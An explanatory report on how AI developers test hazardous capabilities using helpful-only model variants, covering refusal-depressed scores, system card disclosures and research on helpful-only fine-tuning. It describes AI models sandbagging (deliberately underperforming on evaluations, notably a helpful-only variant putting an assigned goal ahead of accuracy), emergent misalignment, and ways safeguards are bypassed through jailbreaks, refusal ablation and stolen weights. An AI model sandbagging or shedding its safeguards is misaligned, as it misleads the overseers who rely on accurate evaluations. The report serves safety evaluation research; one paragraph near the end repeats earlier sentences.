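# Helpful-Only Model Variants as References in Hazardous Capability Testing

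## What a helpful-only model is and why hazard tests use one

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Developers typically keep it private. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, make these versions partly to test for hazardous capabilities. For example, they test how much a model could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, or how well it could attack a defended computer system.

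The public version of a model is awkward to test for hazardous capabilities. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to act as a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) assistant. Harmlessness training teaches the model to decline harmful requests or limit its help with them. The finished model will often refuse to answer a question about weapons, so the tester learns very little about whether it could have answered.

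### What a refusal does to a score

Most simple scoring rules count a refusal as a wrong answer. Under such a rule the score mixes ability with willingness:

*score = capability × share of tasks attempted*

Capability here means the share of tasks the model would get right if it tried them all. Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 tasks but refuses 40 of the 100. If it refuses solvable and unsolvable tasks at the same rate, it scores 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 percent.

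The formula assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on the ones it tried, which is often doubtful. If the model refused 40 tasks it could solve, the score would be 30. If it refused the 30 tasks it would have failed anyway, plus 10 others, the score would be 60. Refusals are likely to cluster on the most overtly dangerous questions, which are the ones the tester cares about most.

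The formula also treats every task as either attempted or refused, but real behaviour is less clear-cut. A model may give a safe completion, which is a partial answer that withholds the hazardous detail, and a grader will record it as a failed attempt. In a task with many steps, one refusal near the end can lose the model credit for all the earlier steps. A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may attempt every task and still score far below its ability.

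Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, give a rough idea of how much refusals can lower a score. They started from WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that models almost never refuse. They had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a malicious user might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter rated as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 got 70 to 75 percent on the multiple-choice questions but complied with only 10 to 15 percent of the dangerous requests. If o1 could answer the open-ended versions as well as the multiple-choice ones, a test built from them would have given it a score of 7 to 11 percent. This estimate is imprecise, because open-ended questions are probably harder than multiple choice and 39 questions is a small set.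 But whatever o1's true score on these questions, refusals at that rate would have reduced the measured score to between a tenth and a seventh of it.

### The layers that hold a model back, and four configurations

Harmlessness training changes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so every copy carries its effects. The next layer is the system prompt, instructions that whoever runs the model places ahead of the user's message. It can be changed quickly without altering the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), lists a tighter prompt as a stopgap for cases where the company cannot immediately patch a new way around its protections. The outermost layer is deployment classifiers, separate filters that check the user's request and the model's answer and block what they classify as hazardous. In Anthropic's design,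 the filter updates its classification while the model is still writing its answer.

Developers have protections besides trained refusal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, also lists usage monitoring and checks on who gets access. Monitoring and access checks matter a great deal for the risk in practice, but they act on users and don't lower the score that a tester with access measures. A classifier does lower the score, and its automated reply can look much like a refusal by the model itself.

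Someone who tests a model for hazards may therefore face any of four configurations:

| Configuration | Harmlessness training | Deployment classifiers | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | In place | On | The developer; users get it as it comes |
| Released model, classifiers off | In place | Off | The developer, for itself or for testers it exempts |
| Helpful-only variant | Left out, or countered by training against refusal | Off | The developer |
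| Refusal-removed model | In place at first, its refusals suppressed afterwards | Off | Anyone who holds the weights |

The table has no column for the system prompt because testers can usually write their own. The distinction between a helpful-only variant and a refusal-removed model is also not always clear in practice, because a developer can start from its finished HHH model and train the refusals away, which is close to what an outsider with the weights would do. The developer has more data, more computing power and knowledge of the original training, and a large part of the dispute over which method to use is about how much these advantages matter.

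The phrase "safeguards off" causes confusion because it often means only that the classifiers are off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for exempting trusted users from the company's classifiers, but that exemption alone leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Bowen and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in CyberSecEval 3, a set of cybersecurity tests by Meta. Meta described some of the tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models kept refusing. Bowen and colleagues also criticize Anthropic for not stating how often the "low-refusal" versions it used for Claude 3 and 3.5 refused. Readers need the refusal rate to interpret a low score, whatever the developer calls the configuration.

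### Where helpful-only models came from

The helpful-only model came out of Anthropic's research on AI assistants in 2021 and 2022, where it was used for purposes other than hazard testing. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria for a well-behaved assistant. They noted that helpfulness to the user and harmlessness to others will conflict when someone asks for help with a harmful activity.

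The next step was to train for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had paid workers hold conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the worse one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which predict the reply that people would favour, and used the predictions as the reward when training the assistant further. Because the two sets of data were separate, they could train one assistant on helpfulness alone and another on both.

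A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness data or mainly on harmlessness data did much worse than chance when judging the other kind, which showed that the two aims conflicted. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to provoke into harmful output.

The same experiments suggest that large models can learn to refuse without losing general ability, so a refusal is weak evidence of inability. Assistants with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly did better on standard language benchmarks after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness than before it, while smaller ones did worse. The benchmarks covered things like general knowledge and reading, but not hazardous tasks.

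In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a helpful-only model to try to train a harmless one without any human labels for harm. They gave harmful requests to this "helpful-only AI assistant", which answered them. The assistant then criticised its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, rewrote the answer, and repeated this several times. The researchers trained a new model on the final versions, then trained it further using an AI's judgments of which of two replies was less harmful.

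In that pipeline, the researchers already had a helpful-only model because they needed it to make the harmless one. Developers of later models may not have one. Bowen and colleagues observe that a developer may train for several goals at once, including refusal, in which case no snapshot (a copy saved partway through training) has all the other skills without the refusals. The developer then has to build a helpful-only version specifically for the tests.

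### What the score decides

Developers run hazard tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases such a model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development.

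OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, and staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for deeper study. The model in the earlier example could solve 70 percent of the tasks but scored 42. If the indicative threshold were 60 percent, its refusals alone would keep it below the threshold, and it could be released with weaker safeguards than its ability calls for.

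OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent this. They call for tests on a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and OpenAI notes that this may require a separate model variant. The standard covers how the tested model behaves but does not prescribe how to produce it, and developers use different methods.

The frameworks also include some caution about low scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. This caution helps if testers suspect that something is holding a score down, but much less if the depressed score looks like an ordinary low one, because it then appears to rule the threshold out.

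Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, leaves more to judgement. It ties capability thresholds to protections, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety. A score lowered by refusals would be one piece of evidence among others in that argument, and its effect would be harder to trace than under fixed cut-offs.

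Even when a model doesn't refuse, an accurate score depends on elicitation, the use of good prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out what the model can do. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

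### Why measure a version that the public cannot use

Hazard tests use a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, because the released model's protections can fail. A score without refusals can overstate the danger from ordinary use, but it shows what the model could do without those protections. Bowen and colleagues describe several ways they fail. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and new ones keep appearing as developers block the old ones. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own data, and researchers have repeatedly got around the checks on such services. Outsiders or employees may steal the weights, and whoever has them can run the model without any classifier and train the refusals away. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do this from the first day.

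Anthropic's policy covers the same routes. At its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. A low score on the released model can't support the claim about theft, because a thief could remove the refusals.

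A released model can score near zero because it lacks the dangerous ability or because it has the ability and refuses to use it. According to Bowen and colleagues, a model without the ability may be safe even with its weights published. They say a model that has the ability and reliably refuses may be fit for use through the developer's own servers, but the developer should keep the weights secret and be very careful about offering fine-tuning. They therefore want companies to report both the score without refusals, which indicates how bad a failure of the protections would be, and the released model's score, which indicates how well the protections hold against the attacks tried so far.

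A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is incapable of the harm needs a score without refusals, since the released model's score can't establish incapability. This holds even if, as some argue, a developer can make the case for safety by showing either that the model is incapable or that its protections are reliable. Bowen and colleagues respond that planning for later models takes both kinds of evidence.

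How closely a helpful-only variant matches the model a real attacker could use depends on the attacker's access. OpenAI adjusts its tests accordingly and cites fine-tuning as an example of what to add when it plans to publish the weights. For a model that stays on the company's servers, a variant that never refuses probably overstates what a typical jailbreaker can get, though it may be about right for a patient and skilled one.

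The variant is itself a hazard, because anyone who stole it would have no refusals to get past. Bowen and colleagues concede that building one outside the normal training process, just for testing, can add to a company's security risks. They think strict limits on who can use it adequately address this.

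## What developers say in their system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, giving its safety test results and the reasons for releasing it. It is the main way for most outsiders to learn whether a hazard test used a helpful-only variant. Ideally, the developer would explain in the card how the variant differed from the released model, list the tests that used it, and report its scores separately from those of other versions. Developers have done parts of this, and the names they use for these variants keep changing.

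### From "low-refusal" models to snapshots

In 2024 Anthropic ran its hazard tests on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 but did not report their refusal rates. OpenAI's card for o1, from the same year, distinguished "pre-mitigation" from "post-mitigation" models. Those terms show that there are two versions to compare but are less clear about how they differ, since a mitigation could be trained refusal, a classifier or something else.

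By February 2026, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it was running its hazard tests on several snapshots of the model. In his blog review of the card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a check for refusals and sandbagging in those tests. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from four versions of the model: two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or signs that the tested model had considered any of these.

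This partly answers the complaint about Claude 3, because it looks for refusals in the test runs themselves. Anthropic called the check "lightweight", though. A grader that reads transcripts can easily catch an open refusal, but it will have trouble catching a model that gives a plausible wrong answer and writes nothing about its reasons. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone should count on this continuing as models improve.

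### Three versions of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, goes into much more detail. The two models share one set of weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for organisations and individuals Anthropic has vetted. Both had harmlessness training. The helpful-only variant is a third version, which Anthropic kept for testing.

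Anthropic's wording makes the second and third of these easy to confuse. In its section on model evaluations, Anthropic defines the helpful-only version as one that lacks "any safeguards", then in the next paragraph describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities. But Mythos 5.1 still has its trained refusals. In Anthropic's misuse tests, it refused 90.3 percent of the time when given 61 malicious requests in a coding tool, ten times each, with the production safeguards off. It also refused 85.7 percent of the time on 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. On 61 security requests that were sensitive but permitted, it helped 98.4 percent of the time.

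Mythos 5.1 without classifiers is a reasonable stand-in for the model's full ability on tasks that look legitimate, but its score on tasks that look harmful will mostly reflect refusals.

Anthropic seems to have chosen versions for its chemical and biological tests on roughly this basis. Its policy has two thresholds in this area. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts currently needed to develop a new one. Anthropic found that refusals tended to lower results in red teaming, where people try to get dangerous help from the model; in uplift trials, which measure how much difference that help makes; and in the automated tests for CB-1. For these it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated tests for CB-2, in which the model designs or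 makes predictions about biological sequences, on the final Mythos 5.1. Those tasks resemble ordinary computational biology, which may be why refusals were less of a problem.

The CB-1 results were high:

- On two long virology tasks Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- On a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221.
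- On a test of evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores track whether a design would work.

Anthropic writes that "several" of the scores on refusal-prone tests came from the helpful-only snapshot, but it attributes all of them to Mythos 5.1 when discussing the results. A reader can't tell whether the 0.81, which exceeds the threshold by 0.01, is a helpful-only score, and Anthropic gives no separate score for the version with refusals. This ambiguity mattered little here because Anthropic was already treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities. If a later model scored 0.78 on the same task, it would matter a great deal which version produced the score.

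The card is also inconsistent about which snapshots Anthropic used. In the summary of its findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it describes using the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The chapter on agents likewise makes a general statement about the final snapshot before describing a test on the helpful-only variant. The specific descriptions are probably correct, and the general statements look like text that nobody updated. But someone who read only the summary would misunderstand what the biology scores measure.

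Anthropic discloses two further problems with the variant itself. First, the helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic had described similar behaviour in June in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It believes the effect does not significantly change its conclusions, which is plausible for CB-1, where the scores were high anyway. As with Claude 3, a refusal rate for each test would make this easier to judge.

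The second problem affects the CB-2 judgement. Biology experts who worked with the variant gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it was overoptimistic, made order-of-magnitude errors and rarely came up with new ideas. Anthropic cites much the same weaknesses as reasons for placing the model below CB-2. But it also writes that these flaws, while not unique to helpful-only variants, may be more pronounced in the one its red teamers used. If so, some of the evidence for placing the model below CB-2 comes from a version that was worse at science than the released one.

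### The influence-campaign test

The cards describe the effect of refusals most clearly in a test of political manipulation. Anthropic introduced the test in April 2026 with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a web page that summarizes the method, Anthropic ran the test on a helpful-only model from the start to measure raw capability separately from the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic updated the method for Claude Opus 5 and reused the updated version for Mythos 5.1.

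The test is meant to show whether a model could run a covert campaign on social media with little human help. Anthropic's compliance framework sets two tiers for this risk. A model is at Tier 1 if it can automate more than half the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It is at Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight. Tier 2 also requires interpersonal abilities such as building relationships unaided, exploiting trust, and changing what people believe over a long period without their noticing.

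Anthropic places the model in a simulated environment with several social media platforms. The model's task is to run a campaign that lasts several simulated weeks, using tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track how its posts perform. Account bans and limits on how often it can act test whether it can adapt and keep the campaign going.

In one scenario, the model tries to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it tries to worsen divisions between groups within a country. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 48 runs per model. The levels differ in the number of fake personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. Anthropic publishes the median score, out of 32, over the eight runs at the highest difficulty.

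Anthropic gives these results for the helpful-only variants of four models:

| Helpful-only variant of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions of these models consistently refused to engage with the tasks, which plainly violate Anthropic's usage policy. If Anthropic had tested only those versions, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 would have looked equally harmless. The helpful-only versions scored 11 points apart on the first scenario and 6.5 on the second, a clear difference in ability that the refusals had hidden.

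Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model appears to be at or near the highest score the simulation can measure, so the test can no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it. Second, Claude plays the people in the simulation, but Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their beliefs stay changed, which a simulation of this kind can't establish.

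Both points are fair. Saturation means that the model may be more capable than its score indicates. Simulated targets mean that the score may overstate or understate what the model could do to real people, and nobody knows which. In biology, Anthropic could not say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, but treated the model as though it had as a precaution. For manipulation, it instead left the tier open and said that it would keep strengthening its mitigations while it develops a more realistic test.

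Opus 5's position raises a question about where Tier 2 begins. The Opus 5 card describes the helpful-only version as "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation and reports that the fully trained model continued to refuse. But Opus 5 was only 2.5 points behind Mythos 5.1 on the polarization scenario. The gap on voter suppression was 6 points, so perhaps Anthropic gave that scenario more weight or relied on evidence other than the scores. A fairly modest change in scores can apparently move a model from well below the threshold to inside its range.

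Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training" was more capable than Opus 5 on the influence test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. This places Opus 5.5 near the top of the scale, where the test is least informative. Opus 5.5 also matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all the cybersecurity tests in the card, so the ordering on the influence test doesn't simply follow general ability.

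The word "reduced" in that description matters because a variant with reduced harmlessness training could still hold back in some areas. Anthropic also uses "reduced" for the influence test on Mythos 5.1, but in the biology section of the same card it describes harmlessness safeguards as "removed". Anthropic may have used the same variant in both places and described it loosely, or it may have used two variants trained differently.

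### The call for two scores

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that developers should report both pre- and post-mitigation results. They reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions of a model, did not use standardized methods, and often described results too vaguely to inform policy. They proposed mandatory disclosure of both sets of results to approved government bodies, standard evaluation methods, and a minimum level of public transparency.

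The first complaint applies less to Anthropic than it once did. For the influence test, Anthropic reports the helpful-only variant's score and describes what the released model did. It also reports some cybersecurity results with and without safeguards. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, published earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most of the cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, the two performed comparably. This example shows why Bowen and colleagues want both results, since a policymaker who saw only the results with safeguards would conclude that offensive ability had not changed, and one who saw only the results without them would not learn that the safeguards had offset the increase.

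For biology the complaint still holds, at least for Mythos 5.1. There is one score per test, and it may come from either version.

A "with safeguards" score has also become harder to interpret, because when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, show how much this can distort a result. On one set of coding tasks, the listed attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26 percent, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 percent of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the listed rate almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8.

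Prompt injection is not a hazardous capability, but the same thing would happen in a hazard test run with the classifiers on. The simple formula for refusals gives a blocked task zero, whereas with a fallback model the task gets the older model's score. The result is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user would get, but it is very weak evidence of Fable 5.1's own ability and would be a poor substitute for a helpful-only score.

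The phrase "safeguards disabled" remains ambiguous in the most recent results. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled" rediscovered 81.3 percent. The phrase probably means only that the classifiers were off. Trained refusals probably did not lower Opus 5.5's score much, since Anthropic lets even ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in its system card.

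Anthropic lets even ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in its system card.

Anthropic's cards show that a change of method can affect results even within one company. Between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the virology questions with images so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. The update reversed the order of two models: Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it's probably right, since both models are far above the expert average. But Mythos 5.1's score on one of the long virology tasks is also within a few hundredths of the threshold that Anthropic calls notable. Comparisons between companies must be even less reliable, because each company chooses its own tests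 and builds its own variants.

Vagueness is a harder complaint to settle, because a developer can publish a lot of numbers without explaining what would change its decision. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card quotes an exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what kind of higher number would have changed it. A helpful-only variant can make the score more accurate, but someone still has to decide in advance what the score means.

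Anthropic also disclosed that the version of Mythos 5.2 it gave to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was stronger at AI research than the one it released. Outside testers can therefore receive a model that differs from the public one in ways unrelated to refusals.

Here is how the cards describe their variants:

| Model | Name for the variant | Tests that used it | What the developer published |
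|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 and 3.5 (2024) | "Low-refusal" | Hazard tests | No refusal rate |
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | "Pre-mitigation" | Hazard tests | Results for pre- and post-mitigation models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | "Helpful-only snapshot" | Hazard tests | A refusal check that pooled four versions |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | "Helpful-only" | Influence campaigns | A judgement on the variant, and the released model's refusals |
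| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | "Helpful-only", with safeguards "removed" or training "reduced" | Chemical and biological tests for CB-1, red teaming, influence campaigns | Separate influence scores; weapons scores under the model's name |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | "Helpful-only", with "reduced safety training" | Influence campaigns | A ranking between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |

Other developers' public documents can be much thinner. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, compared Anthropic's roughly 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that Google often described a test and what it had learned without giving the result, and he found several such cases in Anthropic's card. Naming the variant wouldn't help the reader much when the developer withholds the score. If a developer doesn't name the variant, it may still have tested more than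 the released model.

OpenAI has committed to testing versions that almost never refuse, but readers still need to know which variant it tested in each domain before they can compare its scores with Anthropic's.

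## The case for a variant trained by the developer

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on text. It mostly learns to follow instructions, use tools and reason through long problems in the later stages, called post-training. The developer has everything needed to train a helpful-only variant: the pretrained weights, the snapshots, and the data and reward signals for each later stage. It can put the pretrained model through the same post-training as the released version without the harmlessness part, or train a late snapshot not to refuse. Either way, the variant shares nearly all its training with the released model, so a gap between their scores on a hazard test should come almost entirely from differences in willingness to help.

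An outsider who has only the weights can suppress the model's refusals, perhaps with some loss of ability, but can't rerun the training that gave the model its skills.

The variant needs post-training. A model that has only been pretrained has had no harmlessness training, but it is a poor subject for most hazard tests because it follows instructions badly and has not learned to use tools. It would probably fail at a long task such as Anthropic's influence-campaign test, and a tester could easily mistake the failure for a lack of manipulative ability.

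The developer's variant also suits the claim that the tests have to support. Suppose a developer wants to argue that a thief who stole the weights could not do much harm with them. If the developer can't get a dangerous result after removing the refusals with all its own data and computing power, a thief who only strips out the refusals probably can't either. (A thief who also trains the model on the hazardous task might do better.)

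All this assumes that the variant complies, tries its best, and keeps the released model's abilities. The earlier formula for refusals needs another term to cover this:

*score = variant's capability × share of tasks attempted × share of those attempted in earnest*

Suppose the variant could solve 70 percent of the tasks, the same as the released model, but it refuses 5 percent of them and deliberately fails 10 percent of the rest. Its score would be 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 59.9 percent, just under the 60 percent threshold in the earlier example. This formula is rough, like the earlier one, but faults that look minor individually can together change the result of a test.

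### What Anthropic's policy used to require

Anthropic once committed to this kind of testing, in version 2.2 of its policy from May 2025. It could conclude that a model was safely below a threshold only if researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results from it. The company agreed to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test "models without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training) that could obscure these capabilities". At a minimum, it would fine-tune the test model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. If it could not show that the model was below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

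Under the standard, Anthropic considered only improvements that a moderately resourced group could make without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, not the absolute capability ceiling. It added some headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. The 2023 version set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers.

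In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy from scratch, and the current version, 3.4, no longer includes the commitment to test without harmlessness training. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability and alignment evaluations for each model the report covers, and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. It does not specify which version of a model it will test or how low that version's refusal rate has to be.

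The current policy provides for outside reviewers, who must know how evaluations can mislead. They could object if a Risk Report relied on scores from a model that refused. But Anthropic has to commission a full review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

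Anthropic's 2026 system cards show that it has kept using helpful-only variants since it rewrote its policy, so the change has made little visible difference so far. But Anthropic could now stop testing them without breaking the policy. OpenAI's written standard, which requires a negligible refusal rate, is now firmer than Anthropic's.

### Testing the variants themselves

The most direct evidence on whether helpful-only models behave as the argument assumes comes from *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. The research was part of MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, and Anthropic's fellows programme. The researchers asked four things about helpful-only models:

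- whether the training makes them misaligned more broadly;
- whether their willingness to comply extends beyond the requests they trained on;
- whether they will still refuse when told to;
- whether they have a consistent identity as helpful-only models.

They examined five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B modified by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. Only the Claude variants bear directly on the case for developer-trained models, but the other two are useful for comparison.

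The researchers don't know how most of these models were trained, so they also trained their own. They started from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and two Qwen models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all of which already had harmlessness training. They trained each model to comply with harmful requests, first by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They mixed in mathematics problems to maintain the models' general abilities. This is a simple way to train against refusal, and a developer preparing a variant for important tests may well use a more elaborate method.

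Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's safety training, so the researchers checked whether the compliance examples had caused the faults. They repeated the fine-tuning stage with the same amount of benign data in place of the alignment-relevant examples. These control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned, which suggests the content of the training caused the faults. The control covered only the fine-tuning stage, not the reinforcement learning.

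The simple training got the models to comply, even with requests beyond the training examples. The researchers trained the Qwen models entirely in English, but the models complied at high rates with harmful requests in Chinese. They also refused less often on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which the training did not cover. This helps hazard testing because no developer can include every kind of dangerous request in the training data.

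### Why leaving out harmlessness training may not be enough

The same-run argument is most appealing when the developer never adds refusals and so never has to remove them. The researchers tried something similar with open-source pretrained models, teaching them to follow instructions using only benign mathematics transcripts that contained no refusals. The models learned to follow instructions on other topics too, but some still often refused harmful requests.

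A likely explanation is that recent pretraining data contains a lot of text by or about AI assistants that refuse requests, so a model that learns to act as an assistant also learns to refuse some requests. If so, the problem will probably get worse as more of that text accumulates online.

A developer could respond by adding some anti-refusal training to the early branch. But the researchers found that anti-refusal training often produced more emergent misalignment in a pretrained model than in a finished HHH one. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on something much narrower. The result may be surprising, since the pretrained model has no trained refusals to remove. Perhaps HHH training gives the model a stable character that survives the anti-refusal training, while the pretrained model's character is less stable.

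These experiments were much smaller than a frontier developer's post-training, and the additional data might remove either effect. Still, they weaken the idea that a variant from early in the run is automatically a cleaner reference than one made from the finished model. The developer's data and computing power remain an advantage, but it has to use them to check for refusals that it never trained in.

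### Which faults would lower a score

Most faults in the existing variants concern how the models behave, and a model can behave badly while still showing everything it can do. A hazard tester mainly needs to know which faults would make a model look less capable than it is.

Residual refusals directly lower a score. Most of the helpful-only models complied with almost all harmful requests, but the Sonnet 4.5 variant and, to a lesser extent, the Opus 4.5 variant sometimes refused on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and on several other tests. Anthropic trained both, so access to the original training run does not guarantee near-complete compliance.

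StrongREJECT covers a broad mix of harmful requests, and a model's refusal rate on it may differ from its rate on technical questions in a field such as virology. The Mythos 5.1 variant's occasional refusals in biology show that refusals do occur in real hazard tests. Open refusals are also the easiest fault to correct for, since a tester can count them.

Sandbagging also lowers a score and is harder to spot. The researchers reused an existing test in which a model does simple arithmetic after reading that a high score will interfere with the goal in its system prompt. Most of the helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their HHH counterparts or less, but the Opus 4.5 variant sandbagged much more often than its HHH version when given an explicit goal.

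The models' reasoning suggests why. The HHH version often identified the situation as an evaluation and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Some of the gap therefore comes from the helpful-only version doing what its instructions implied, which is roughly what its training teaches. The HHH version's lower rate partly reflects the model noticing the test, so it is not pure evidence of honesty.

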